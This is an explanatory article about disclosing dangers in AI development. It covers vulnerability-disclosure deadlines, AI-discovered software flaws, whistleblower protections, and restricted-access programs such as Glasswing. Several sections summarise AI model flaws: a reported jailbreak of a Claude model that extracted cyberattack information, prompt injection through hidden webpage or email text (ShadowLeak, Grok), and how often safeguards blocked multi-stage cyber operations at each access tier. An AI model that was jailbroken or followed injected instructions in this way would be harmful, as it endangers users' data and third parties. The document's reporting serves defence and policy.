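# Disclosing dangers in AI development: repair deadlines, public accounts and whistleblower protection

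## How a danger in an AI system becomes known, and who can repair it

People who build, test or study artificial intelligence (AI) often learn of a danger before the public does. Disclosure means telling someone who can remove the danger, and eventually telling everyone else. Most of the rules come from two older traditions, coordinated disclosure in computer security and whistleblowing in employment law. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw privately tells whoever can repair it before telling the public. A whistleblower is a worker who reports a hazard or wrongdoing, and the law, within limits, forbids the employer from punishing the worker for it.

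Both traditions are now relevant to companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, because AI development produces three kinds of findings. An AI model may find a flaw in somebody else's software, somebody may find a flaw in an AI model, or an employee may know that the company is doing something unsafe or has told the public something untrue.

### Software flaws that AI finds

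A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and some last for decades. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, a free operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found it with no human help after an initial request to look for one.

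The flaw was in the code OpenBSD uses to track data it has sent over the internet. The computer at the other end confirms which ranges of bytes have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each range was plausible, but not the start, so an attacker could name a start about two billion positions away from any real one. At that distance, the subtraction OpenBSD used to compare positions overflowed, and the system treated the same number as both below one value and above another, which should be impossible. It then deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the one it had just deleted, and crashed. An attacker could crash a machine this way remotely and repeatedly. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost up to $20,000.

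Whoever uses the model to examine the code learns of such a flaw first. Here that was a research team, but it could as well be a criminal with a comparable model. The finder usually cannot repair the product, so the vendor must or, for open-source software such as OpenBSD, the project's maintainers, who are often unpaid. Until they do, everyone who runs the software is at risk and can do little about it because they don't know of the flaw.

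A repair here means a patch, a corrected piece of code, that users have installed. Machines stay open to attack during the patch gap, the time between a patch's release and its installation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has warned that a patch generally does not remove an attacker who is already inside a system, according to Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules*.

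### Flaws in AI models

A model flaw is a way an AI model or its safeguards fail, whether or not any code is faulty. The safeguards include training and filters meant to stop the model from helping with, say, a cyberattack. A trick that gets past them is called a jailbreak.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives an outside account of what followed. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Anthropic's *Redeploying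 Fable 5* describes a smaller danger, saying that the technique had given access only to routine defensive security work. Anthropic knew the technical details, but it also had a product to restore, and CNAS had qualified its own claim with "apparently". The repair was a new classifier, a program that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to another model.

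Other model flaws involve prompt injection, in which an AI assistant may follow an attacker's text hidden in a webpage or email as if the user had written it. Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) compares this to leaving a fake instruction in a document for the assistant to read. ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT, needed no click from the victim. The security firm Radware reported it privately to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability*, OpenAI had fixed it by early August and marked it resolved on 3 September, and Radware had seen no attackers using it.

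Outside researchers were the first to learn of both flaws, but a company's own testers and ordinary users also find problems like these. When a model runs on its developer's servers, only the developer can repair it. Until it does so, a jailbreak endangers third parties, because the user is the one misusing the model. The person at risk from a hidden instruction is the user whose mail or files the assistant can open.

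Repairs to a model are also less complete than repairs to an operating system. A programmer can stop a particular attack on OpenBSD by adding the missing check, but changing a model's safeguard only lowers the rate at which an attack succeeds, and a reworded attack may still get through. Language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, as The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* explains, and Malwarebytes cites experts who doubt that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. However, when a developer changes a safeguard on its own servers, the change reaches every user at once, with no patch gap.

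### What employees know

US Senator Warren and US Representative Trahan (2024) cited press reports of an unsafe test in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2022, before OpenAI released its model GPT-4, Microsoft tested it in India inside a new version of the Bing search engine, although OpenAI's safety board had not yet approved it. Microsoft at first falsely denied this in public, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke up and journalists pursued the matter.

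Nobody could have discovered the missing approval by examining Bing. A security researcher can send the malformed message to an OpenBSD machine and watch it crash, but a skipped review leaves its traces in meetings and internal records. Employees therefore learn of it first and may be the only people able to discover it. The product's users are at risk and do not know that they are part of a test. The gravest hazards also endanger the public. The repair is to stop the practice and correct the statement. Managers can stop the practice, and if they do not, a regulator with the necessary power can make them. Outsiders can see the correction, but they can seldom tell whether the practice has stopped.

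### The steps of coordinated disclosure

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure). *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* distinguishes several roles. The finder discovers the flaw, the vendor made or maintains the product, and deployers run it and must install the fix. Sometimes a coordinator, such as CERT/CC, mediates between them.

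The process starts when the finder of a flaw reports it privately, often with a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the attack works. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) advises vendors to publish instructions for finders and to respond within a set time, for example two to three business days. CISA issued the guide jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

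The next step is triage, which means checking whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. AI models can write reports much faster than maintainers can read them, so finders now do some of this work themselves. At Anthropic, Carlini and colleagues had another copy of the model judge whether each bug was real and interesting. Professional human triagers then checked the most severe bugs before they were reported to maintainers. Contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. This filtering reduces the number of poor reports maintainers receive, but it delays the start of repairs.

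The vendor or maintainer then writes the fix. CISA and its partners suggest searching the product for other flaws of the same kind and showing the fix to the finder, who can confirm that it works.

A vendor makes a fix available by releasing a new version. In a silent fix, the release notes do not mention the flaw. Users are then far less likely to install the new version, because they cannot tell an urgent repair from a routine update.

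Installation is in the hands of the deployers, which may mean a hospital's technicians or somebody with an old laptop.

Publication normally includes an advisory and a CVE identifier, the standard reference number for a publicly disclosed vulnerability. A good advisory covers the affected versions, the root cause, whether attackers are already using the flaw, and what readers can do about it. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims for the agency, the vendor and the finder to publish at the same time. Publication often accompanies the release of a fix instead of waiting until users have installed it, because people need to hear of a fix to install it. CERT/CC also places public awareness before deployment in its list of phases. A finder may still hold back the technical details for some weeks longer.

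A public account goes further than an advisory by explaining what went wrong, who was affected, what the company repaired and what remains unknown.

Between the report and publication, those who know of the flaw are usually under an embargo, an agreement to keep it secret, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. Anthropic (2026) tries to reduce this with a public dashboard and a ledger of hashes. The dashboard counts the findings that the company has discovered, triaged, disclosed and seen repaired. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a document. Anthropic publishes the hash first and the document later, so anyone can confirm from the match that the company has not rewritten the finding in between.

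### The whistleblower's route

Employees usually take a concern to their manager first. This is the quickest way to get a repair if the manager agrees, but it is risky if the manager is the problem. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI. Kim alleges that his supervisor rejected his calls for safeguards on the chatbot Grok, then fired him just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leadership. xAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment, so this is only one side's account. If his account is true, the firing was retaliation, which means punishing someone for making a report, including by dismissal or demotion.

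An internal reporting channel can let employees raise a danger without going through their manager. OpenAI told senators that it had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the line had received and how many had reached the board. These were sensible questions, because a hotline adds little if its reports go only to the same managers.

The next step is to report to the authorities. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a reference for staff at AI companies, lists the California Attorney General, federal authorities and the European AI Office, which has an online reporting tool, among the possible recipients. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's confidentiality agreements broke federal law. Kodama and Chen suggest seeing a lawyer before making any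 disclosure, even through an internal channel.

The press is usually the last resort, and people often turn to it after they have left. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI. He resigned and then argued in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 that the company was not being careful enough, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Former employees have not always been free to talk. OpenAI's contracts used to contain non-disparagement clauses, which forbid a worker to criticize the company, and a former employee who broke one could lose all the equity they had earned there. The company said in 2024 that it would stop using and enforcing these clauses.

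### Whom to tell, how long to wait, and what protects the teller

A researcher who finds a software flaw and an employee worried about a skipped safety review both have to work out whom to tell first, how long to wait before telling anyone else, and what protects them if the recipient reacts badly. CERT/CC describes participants in coordinated disclosure as repeatedly asking what they should do and who else needs to know what, and when, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. An employee could ask the same questions.

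The answers differ because the people who receive the reports have different reasons to listen. A maintainer who hears of a 27-year-old bug mostly wants it fixed and may not have written it, whereas a manager who hears that a launch skipped its safety review may have ordered the launch.

Outside researchers and employees also need different protection. An outside researcher fears a lawsuit, prosecution under anti-hacking laws or the loss of an account, and needs a safe harbor, which is a promise or law that shields good-faith research from these. The sample wording from CISA and its partners commits the vendor to treat research within its rules as authorized and, if a third party sues, to make that authorization known. An employee depends on the rules for protected disclosures, which are reports for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate. Whether a report is protected depends on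 who receives it. Kodama and Chen list supervisors, certain colleagues and public authorities as recipients under California's AI law, but not newspapers or outside safety groups. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The company said that they had mishandled sensitive information, while a member of Congress said that it looked like the firing of whistleblowers. OpenAI did not identify the information, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between these descriptions.

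### Why the wait is disputed

Publishing a description of a flaw can help anyone who wants to exploit it, and if no fix exists, users learn only that they are exposed. CERT/CC gives this as the main reason to coordinate disclosure, but concedes that no formula gives the best balance between informing users and helping attackers.

Keeping a flaw secret reduces the pressure on the vendor to fix it and leaves users unable to protect themselves. CERT/CC observes that a flaw with a catchy name and a press campaign is technically no more dangerous than one without, but the attention can force a vendor to give it higher priority. Publicity does not always lead vendors to fix the most serious flaw first, however. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid people who found flaws in AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, but issued no public advisories. People with older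 versions may never learn that they are exposed, because security scanners look for CVE identifiers and these flaws had none.

An embargo also does not guarantee secrecy. Every additional participant makes a leak more likely, and a second party may find the same flaw independently, which is known as rediscovery. In an article whose abstract Schneier (2026) posted in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Melissa Hathaway argues that AI models now find exploitable flaws at unprecedented speed and that repair must accelerate before adversaries take advantage. Faster discovery lengthens the wait for repairs by adding to the queue, and it also makes rediscovery during that wait more likely.

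The case for delaying disclosure is somewhat weaker for employees' concerns. News that a company skipped a safety review is of little use to an attacker, although an insider's evidence may include a working jailbreak or trade secrets. Delay can also make a warning come too late to help. Warren and Trahan noted in 2024 that OpenAI employees appeared to have raised their safety concerns publicly only after a product was released.

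Security researchers often try to prevent disputes over when to make a flaw public by setting a disclosure deadline. They report the flaw privately to the vendor and publish it after a fixed number of days. The vendor knows the publication date from the first day and has a reason to finish the repair before then.

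## Whether the repair or a fixed deadline should decide when a flaw is published

Some finders of software flaws don't set a publication deadline. OpenAI usually waits until the vendor or maintainer agrees to publication. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, publishes after a fixed number of days even if no fix exists. Anthropic also sets deadlines but will move them for a maintainer who is making progress. AI has raised the number of flaws these finders report, so their rules now affect far more software. In November 2026, within three days of each other, Project Zero and Anthropic announced much shorter deadlines.

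### Letting the repair set the date

Supporters of waiting argue that the people writing the fix should choose when a flaw is published, because early publication can help attackers. Project Zero (2019) describes this as the premise of traditional coordinated disclosure, which its researchers had tried and given up.

OpenAI adopted a version of this approach in June 2025, when it announced in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that its timelines for disclosing flaws in other people's software would be open-ended by default. It expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might need closer work with maintainers and more time to repair well. It kept the right to publish when it saw a public interest in doing so.

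OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) keeps reports private at first and usually requires the vendor's or maintainer's explicit consent before publication. OpenAI may publish without consent if there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, or if the vendor cannot be reached, does not respond or has not acted with appropriate diligence. It may also publish when the law requires it, or to protect people's safety, privacy or property. Instead of publishing, it can report the flaw to CISA or a similar body.

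These exceptions are broad enough to let OpenAI publish almost any neglected flaw. But a vendor cannot tell from them when OpenAI will publish, because "appropriate diligence" is not defined in days and OpenAI says nobody may rely on the policy. OpenAI's rules also require someone at the company to decide that a vendor has had long enough and be willing to annoy it, whereas a fixed deadline leads to publication unless someone intervenes.

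OpenAI does not appear to have added a deadline since. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI set out a five-stage process for handling critical flaws, in which maintainers decide who learns of them first. OpenAI based the process on its work on PHP, a programming language used to run websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months in which PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release, while security companies prepared protections before the flaws became public. Another company, Wiz, had found the same flaws independently, so OpenAI alone could not have kept them secret. The number of flaws waiting for repairs has also grown. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that by early November OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings in Linux. OpenAI's policy sets no date for publishing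 any of them.

Google also waits for the repair before it automatically publishes flaws that outsiders report in its own products. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, this applies to reports from 1 December 2026 that earned their finder at least $10,000, and Google publishes them no sooner than 30 days after the fix. Finders can still publish on their own, and Google asks only for reasonable notice.

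### What vendors say against deadlines

Before shortening its deadlines, Project Zero asked for comments from the vendors to which it reports the most flaws. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) summarizes their replies. Their main worry was that a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving how they make repairs. They also warned that a harsh deadline would push them to fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more severe ones that others had reported, and that some vendors might stop trying if they knew they could not meet it.

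In answers last updated in July 2025, Project Zero acknowledged that some vendors had fixed its bugs at the expense of reports without a deadline. It proposed that more researchers set deadlines, so that vendors would go back to ranking bugs by their impact. That might work if everyone set deadlines of the same length, but they don't. The fix for a serious flaw that Anthropic reports in January 2027 will be due two months before the fix for one that Project Zero reports on the same day, even if Project Zero's is worse. The gap will shrink to one month in February 2027 and close only in January 2028.

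It is harder to say whether vendors would give up. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who predicted that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that volunteer-run projects had fixed all but one of the bugs Project Zero reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, and that the remaining one took 31. This is encouraging, but it covers only the reports of one team with unusually high standards, and maintainers also have to handle everyone else's.

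Commercial vendors have been slower. On 3 November, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of its reports, showed 57 reports from 2026 as closed, and only 19 had taken 30 days or less. The reports to Samsung's mobile and chip divisions took between 36 and 94 days. These vendors had a 90-day deadline and no particular reason to finish in 30, so the figures do not prove that they can't. But most would have to change how they work before 2028.

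### How Project Zero came to use deadlines

Project Zero says its researchers let vendors choose when flaws were published for more than a decade before turning to deadlines. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Delay was safe as long as only the vendor and the finder knew of the flaw. But the researchers had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws, so they wanted vendors to act as if attackers already had them.

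Google's Project Zero began by giving vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reports that the team caused controversy by publishing flaws in Apple and Microsoft products that the companies had not fixed in time, and that it added a grace period in February 2015. If a vendor said before the deadline that it would release a patch on a specific day within the 14 days after it, Project Zero would wait for the patch. This dealt with some cases, such as a vendor whose monthly update was due two days after the deadline. Deadlines would also no longer fall on weekends or public holidays.

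In 2020 Project Zero tried a rule it called "Full 90". Until then, an early fix could lead to early publication. Under the new rule, the team would publish a flaw on day 90 regardless of when the vendor fixed it, unless both sides agreed to an earlier date (Willis, 2020). If a vendor fixed a flaw in 20 days, its users had 70 days to install the patch before the details came out, but if the vendor took all 90, they had none.

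A year later Project Zero replaced this with "90+30" (Willis, 2021), which remained in force until November 2026. A vendor still had 90 days to release a fix. If it did, Project Zero held back the technical details for 30 days after the release so that users could install the fix. In Project Zero's examples, a patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 led to publication on day 113. A patch during the grace period led to publication on day 120. Without a patch or a grace period, Project Zero published the details on day 90. In July 2025 it kept these dates and added an early public notice that a report existed (Willis, 2025).

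Project Zero counted 1,927 reports between February 2015 and July 2025 that were subject to the 90-day deadline with a possible grace period. Vendors fixed 1,629 of the reported flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, so Project Zero says that 96.9% were fixed on time. The other 60 went public without a patch. Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

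These are the team's own figures and they have no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that vendors respond to a deadline by giving up. The grace period also raised the share of deadlines met. Without it, the share would have been about 85%, although some vendors who used the extra days might have finished sooner if they hadn't had them.

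Project Zero's researchers work for Google, which could benefit from a rule that embarrasses Apple or Microsoft. The team says that it treats Google's products the same way and that other Google staff normally have no early access to its reports. The Project Zero list offers some support for the first claim. On 3 November 2026, five of the six listed flaws that had passed their deadline without a fix were in Google's Android system and Pixel phones.

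### Whether publishing an unfixed flaw harms users

The most obvious objection to a deadline is that the finder helps attackers whenever a vendor misses it. Project Zero answered in 2025 that publishing a small number of unfixed flaws makes no real difference to what attackers can do. Its reports usually describe only one of several flaws an attacker would need to combine, and turning it into a reliable attack takes much more work. Anyone able to do that work could probably have found another flaw instead. Patches also tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline, so the exposure is short.

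This answer depends on attacks taking a lot of work to build and on few flaws being unfixed at the deadline. Both conditions now seem less likely to hold. AI models have made it quicker to turn a description of a flaw into an attack, and more flaws will still be unfixed after 30 days than after 90 unless vendors work much faster.

Silvanovich accepts that keeping a flaw secret still has some short-term value, but says this value is falling because attackers are now more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys told Infosecurity Magazine that the vendors' complaint was fair, but that the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline. His argument is convincing only for flaws that attackers would have found before the vendor finished its repair. Publishing other flaws on a fixed date tells attackers about weaknesses they did not know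 about.

### Why Project Zero stopped negotiating

On 13 November 2026 Silvanovich announced a policy called "Full X", under which Project Zero publishes a flaw X days after reporting it. X started at 90. It falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The policy removes the extra 30 days after a patch and the 14-day grace period.

The gradual schedule is a concession to the vendors' main worry, because it gives them more than a year to prepare for the 30-day deadline. Removing the 30-day delay after a patch makes no such concession, but Silvanovich argues that attackers can now compare the old and new versions of a program and work out the flaw almost immediately, so withholding the details for a month mostly gives users a false sense of secrecy. She wants vendors to shorten the patch gap by delivering updates faster, or to protect users in some other way while a repair is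 in progress.

The fixed date also saves Project Zero a great deal of correspondence. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Under the old policy, the team and the vendor often exchanged several rounds of messages about a single report to agree on whether the flaw was fixed and whether the grace period applied. Agreeing is difficult when the code runs on the vendor's own servers, where outsiders cannot inspect it, and more difficult if the vendor has protected users by switching off the affected feature instead of repairing it. Project Zero will still track fixes, but they will no longer change the publication date, and both sides can automate the process.

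Silvanovich lists three exceptions. Flaws that attackers are already using fall under a separate Google policy, which has had a seven-day deadline. If somebody else has already published the details, Project Zero may publish its own. It will also publish if the vendor asks. All three bring publication forward, so a vendor can't use any of them to ask for more time.

Silvanovich says that Project Zero will still make rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. Those took 216 days. According to Project Zero, the team had extended its deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases by July 2025. Four of those extensions were for flaws already under attack, where the original deadline was only seven days.

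CERT/CC has long published flaws on a schedule that it is willing to negotiate. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it discloses them 45 days after the initial report whether or not a patch exists, but it will negotiate another date when necessary, for instance if the repair requires changing an established standard. Its *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* recommends that both sides treat a stated number of days as the start of a negotiation rather than a hard deadline. That is sensible advice for a finder with a few open reports. Project Zero followed something like it for years but stopped when the number of reports made it unworkable.

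### Anthropic's shorter but more flexible deadlines

Anthropic announced new disclosure deadlines on 16 November 2026 for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it aims to publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. The previous deadline was 90 days regardless of severity. For flaws under active attack, Anthropic still aims for seven days.

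The company gives much the same reasons as Project Zero. In its announcement, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it says the old norms assumed that repairs happened at human speed and that others were unlikely to find the same flaw. It thinks neither is still true, because models can help write repairs and a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will still negotiate its deadlines. A vendor or maintainer who is making progress as the deadline approaches can ask for 14 more days, or for seven more if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Anthropic may also adjust a deadline when a repair is exceptionally complex. If a maintainer has not answered after 15 days (previously 30), Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It publishes when the deadline expires, even if the maintainer still has not replied.

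Anthropic expects 30 days to be too short for some software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) mentions critical infrastructure, where operators cannot easily install updates, and flaws that require a change to internet standards. In these cases the company will agree on a timeline with the vendor. The new rules do not cover flaws that an AI model has found and no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for checking open-source code. Anthropic did not say what deadline applies to them. This gap is significant because a company can produce more of these findings than any other kind.

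Anthropic's record under its old policy raises a question about how firm the new dates will be. Help Net Security notes that in November the company had still not published serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier and that were past their deadline. It gave those maintainers 30 more days. This was considerate, but it means the company had not consistently enforced a deadline three times as long as the one it was about to introduce.

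The two organizations also disagree about what should happen after a patch. Anthropic generally waits another 30 days (previously 45) before it releases the full technical details, so that people have time to install the update. Silvanovich considers such a delay pointless because attackers can read the patch. A capable attacker may need only the patch, but the lack of a written explanation might slow a less capable one, so how much the delay protects users depends on how many attackers still need that explanation.

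### Whether severity should change the date

Anthropic gives vendors 15 fewer days for a serious flaw than for a minor one. Silvanovich argues that severity should not affect the deadline, because it determines how much harm a flaw can do to users but not how likely an attacker is to find it. A vendor may reasonably decide to live with a minor bug, such as a crash that no attacker can turn into anything worse, but attackers can still find it.

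The risk of leaving a flaw unfixed depends on both the chance that an attacker finds it and the damage the attacker could then do. Silvanovich's argument is about the chance, but Anthropic's rules make more sense when one considers the damage. Each day that a severe flaw stays open does users more harm on average, so a vendor that cannot fix everything at once ought to fix the worst flaws first, and an earlier deadline encourages this. This partly answers the vendors' complaint about distorted priorities, though only among the flaws that Anthropic reports.

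However, publishing a flaw that has no fix is also more harmful when the flaw is severe. If a vendor misses both of Anthropic's deadlines, attackers get the details of the severe flaw 15 days before those of the minor one. An earlier deadline for severe flaws therefore makes sense only if it gets vendors to fix them sooner. CERT/CC says that an especially serious threat may lead to earlier or later disclosure.

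Silvanovich's premise is also not obviously true. Attackers want flaws they can use, so they will presumably search harder in code that could give them control of a phone than in code that could only crash a program. Her claim is more plausible if attackers run a model over a whole program and keep whatever it finds, a kind of search that AI has made easier.

The dispute affects fewer flaws than one might expect. Project Zero reports only flaws of substantial severity, so most of them would probably fall under Anthropic's shorter deadline anyway. A bigger difference is that Anthropic's deadlines require somebody to decide how severe a flaw is. When Anthropic and the maintainer disagree, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's opinion unless there is credible evidence of an attack. A maintainer who persuades Anthropic that a high-severity flaw is a medium one gains 15 days. Project Zero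 said in 2025 that it rarely disagreed with developers about severity, but its deadlines did not depend on severity at that time.

### The same flaw under each policy

Suppose a finder reports a high-severity flaw to a vendor on 4 January 2027. Nobody is exploiting the flaw, and nobody else publishes it. The table gives the publication dates if the vendor releases a fix on day 20 (24 January) and if it never releases one.

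| Whose policy | Fixed on 24 January | Never fixed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No set date; usually when the vendor agrees | No set date; OpenAI may publish if it thinks the vendor has not been diligent |
| Project Zero | 4 April | 4 April |
| Anthropic | 24 January, with full technical details around 23 February | 3 February, or 17 February with the 14-day extension |
| CERT/CC | 18 February, open to negotiation | 18 February, open to negotiation |

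The Project Zero date in the example is based on the assumption that the 90-day deadline still applies to reports made before 2 February. Silvanovich does not say what will happen to reports still open on that day. When the team changed its rules in 2020, Willis specified that the new rule covered only flaws reported on or after its starting date. The team's public list also gives each report its own deadline, such as 28 January 2027 for a flaw reported on 30 October 2026. If Project Zero applied the 60-day deadline to open reports instead, the flaw in the example would become public on 5 March.

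Counting from the date of the report can make a flaw public before one that was reported earlier. A flaw that Project Zero reports on 2 February gets 60 days and becomes public on 3 April, one day before the flaw it reported four weeks earlier. Anthropic's change creates a similar jump in deadlines. If Anthropic had reported the serious flaw on 31 December 2026, the vendor would have had until 31 March 2027.

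Under Anthropic's rules, the date in the example also depends on the maintainer's response and on whether attackers are already using the flaw. If the maintainer does not reply, Anthropic would aim to call in a coordinator on 19 January and would still publish on 3 February. If the maintainer replies and convinces Anthropic that the flaw is of medium severity, the date would move to 18 February. If attackers were already using the flaw when Anthropic reported it, the target would be 11 January, with a possible extension to 18 January.

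When a vendor repairs a flaw quickly, the first stage of Full X allows more time before publication than the policy it replaced. Under 90+30, Project Zero would have published the details of the fixed flaw on 23 February, but now it will wait until 4 April. This advantage disappears as the deadline gets shorter. Once the 30-day rule applies in 2028, a vendor that releases a fix on day 20 will leave its users ten days to install it before the details come out, and one that takes until day 29 will leave them one day.

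## The case for keeping the most dangerous findings among trusted parties

A disclosure deadline can push a vendor to finish a repair in time, but some flaws would take any vendor longer to fix. A weakness in a widely used encryption method affects every product that relies on it, and replacing the method takes years. If the finder published after 30 days, attackers would have the details for nearly all of those years. Even Project Zero made an exception to its deadline for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

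Supporters of limited circulation would give defenders a head start by sharing a dangerous finding only with organizations that can reduce the danger, without committing to a publication date. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The argument for limited circulation is strongest when a few organizations can protect many people and attackers are unlikely to make the same discovery soon.

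### Project Glasswing

Anthropic applied this reasoning to a whole model in April 2026. Instead of releasing Claude Mythos to everyone, it gave the model to about 50 large companies and organizations that manage critical digital infrastructure, through a program called Project Glasswing. Quartz lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and JPMorgan among them. The partners could find and repair flaws in their own systems before criminals had a comparable model. Often the company that found a flaw also made the affected product, so no outsider had to persuade it to act.

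At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the program. Anthropic said that the partners had pushed for this rule because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about becoming targets if attackers knew they were taking part. Read strictly, the rule could have stopped a partner from warning another company that ran the same software. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, argued in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no contract should prevent an organization from warning others of urgent cyber risks.

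Anthropic loosened the rules in May. Partners could now say they belonged to Glasswing and could share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers or the public. They still had to allow time for repairs and hold back details that attackers could use. The new terms let each partner decide whether to share, so outsiders had no right to a warning.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing, whose partners had by then reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, into its Cyber Verification Program. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* describes three tiers of access:

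| Tier | Who can qualify | What Anthropic permits |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams protecting their own organization's systems, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analyzing malicious software, finding and confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access | Internal and government testing teams and security testing firms, but not individuals | Also simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test |
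| Specialized Access | A small group of organizations that Anthropic reviews together with the US government | Also testing high-risk systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |

Existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier without a new review for the models they already used. The tier strongly affects what the model will do. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that required it to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation, with five attempts at each. For a user with no verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34. A maintainer in the lowest tier therefore gets help with defensive work but little help testing whether an attacker could break into a whole system.

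OpenAI also said in September that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first reserve the model's most powerful cyber abilities for trusted testers, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports.

### Gold Eagle

Under Glasswing, a private company chose the trusted parties. The US government has since set up its own channel, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for software flaws that people find with AI. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and the White House (2026) announced it on 14 July. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists its members as the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director, and the directors of CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA gathers foreign communications and protects the government's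 most sensitive networks. The Treasury hosts the clearinghouse, and open-source software providers take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* notes that the open-source organizations and infrastructure companies involved were not named.

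Gold Eagle receives reports of flaws, checks that they are real and removes duplicates. It is also meant to keep organizations from scanning the same code and to work out which repairs are most urgent. The law firm Wiley's client alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) says that Gold Eagle sends its findings to vendors through VINCE, the platform CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure. Participation is voluntary, and CISA asks people with ordinary vulnerability reports to keep using VINCE directly.

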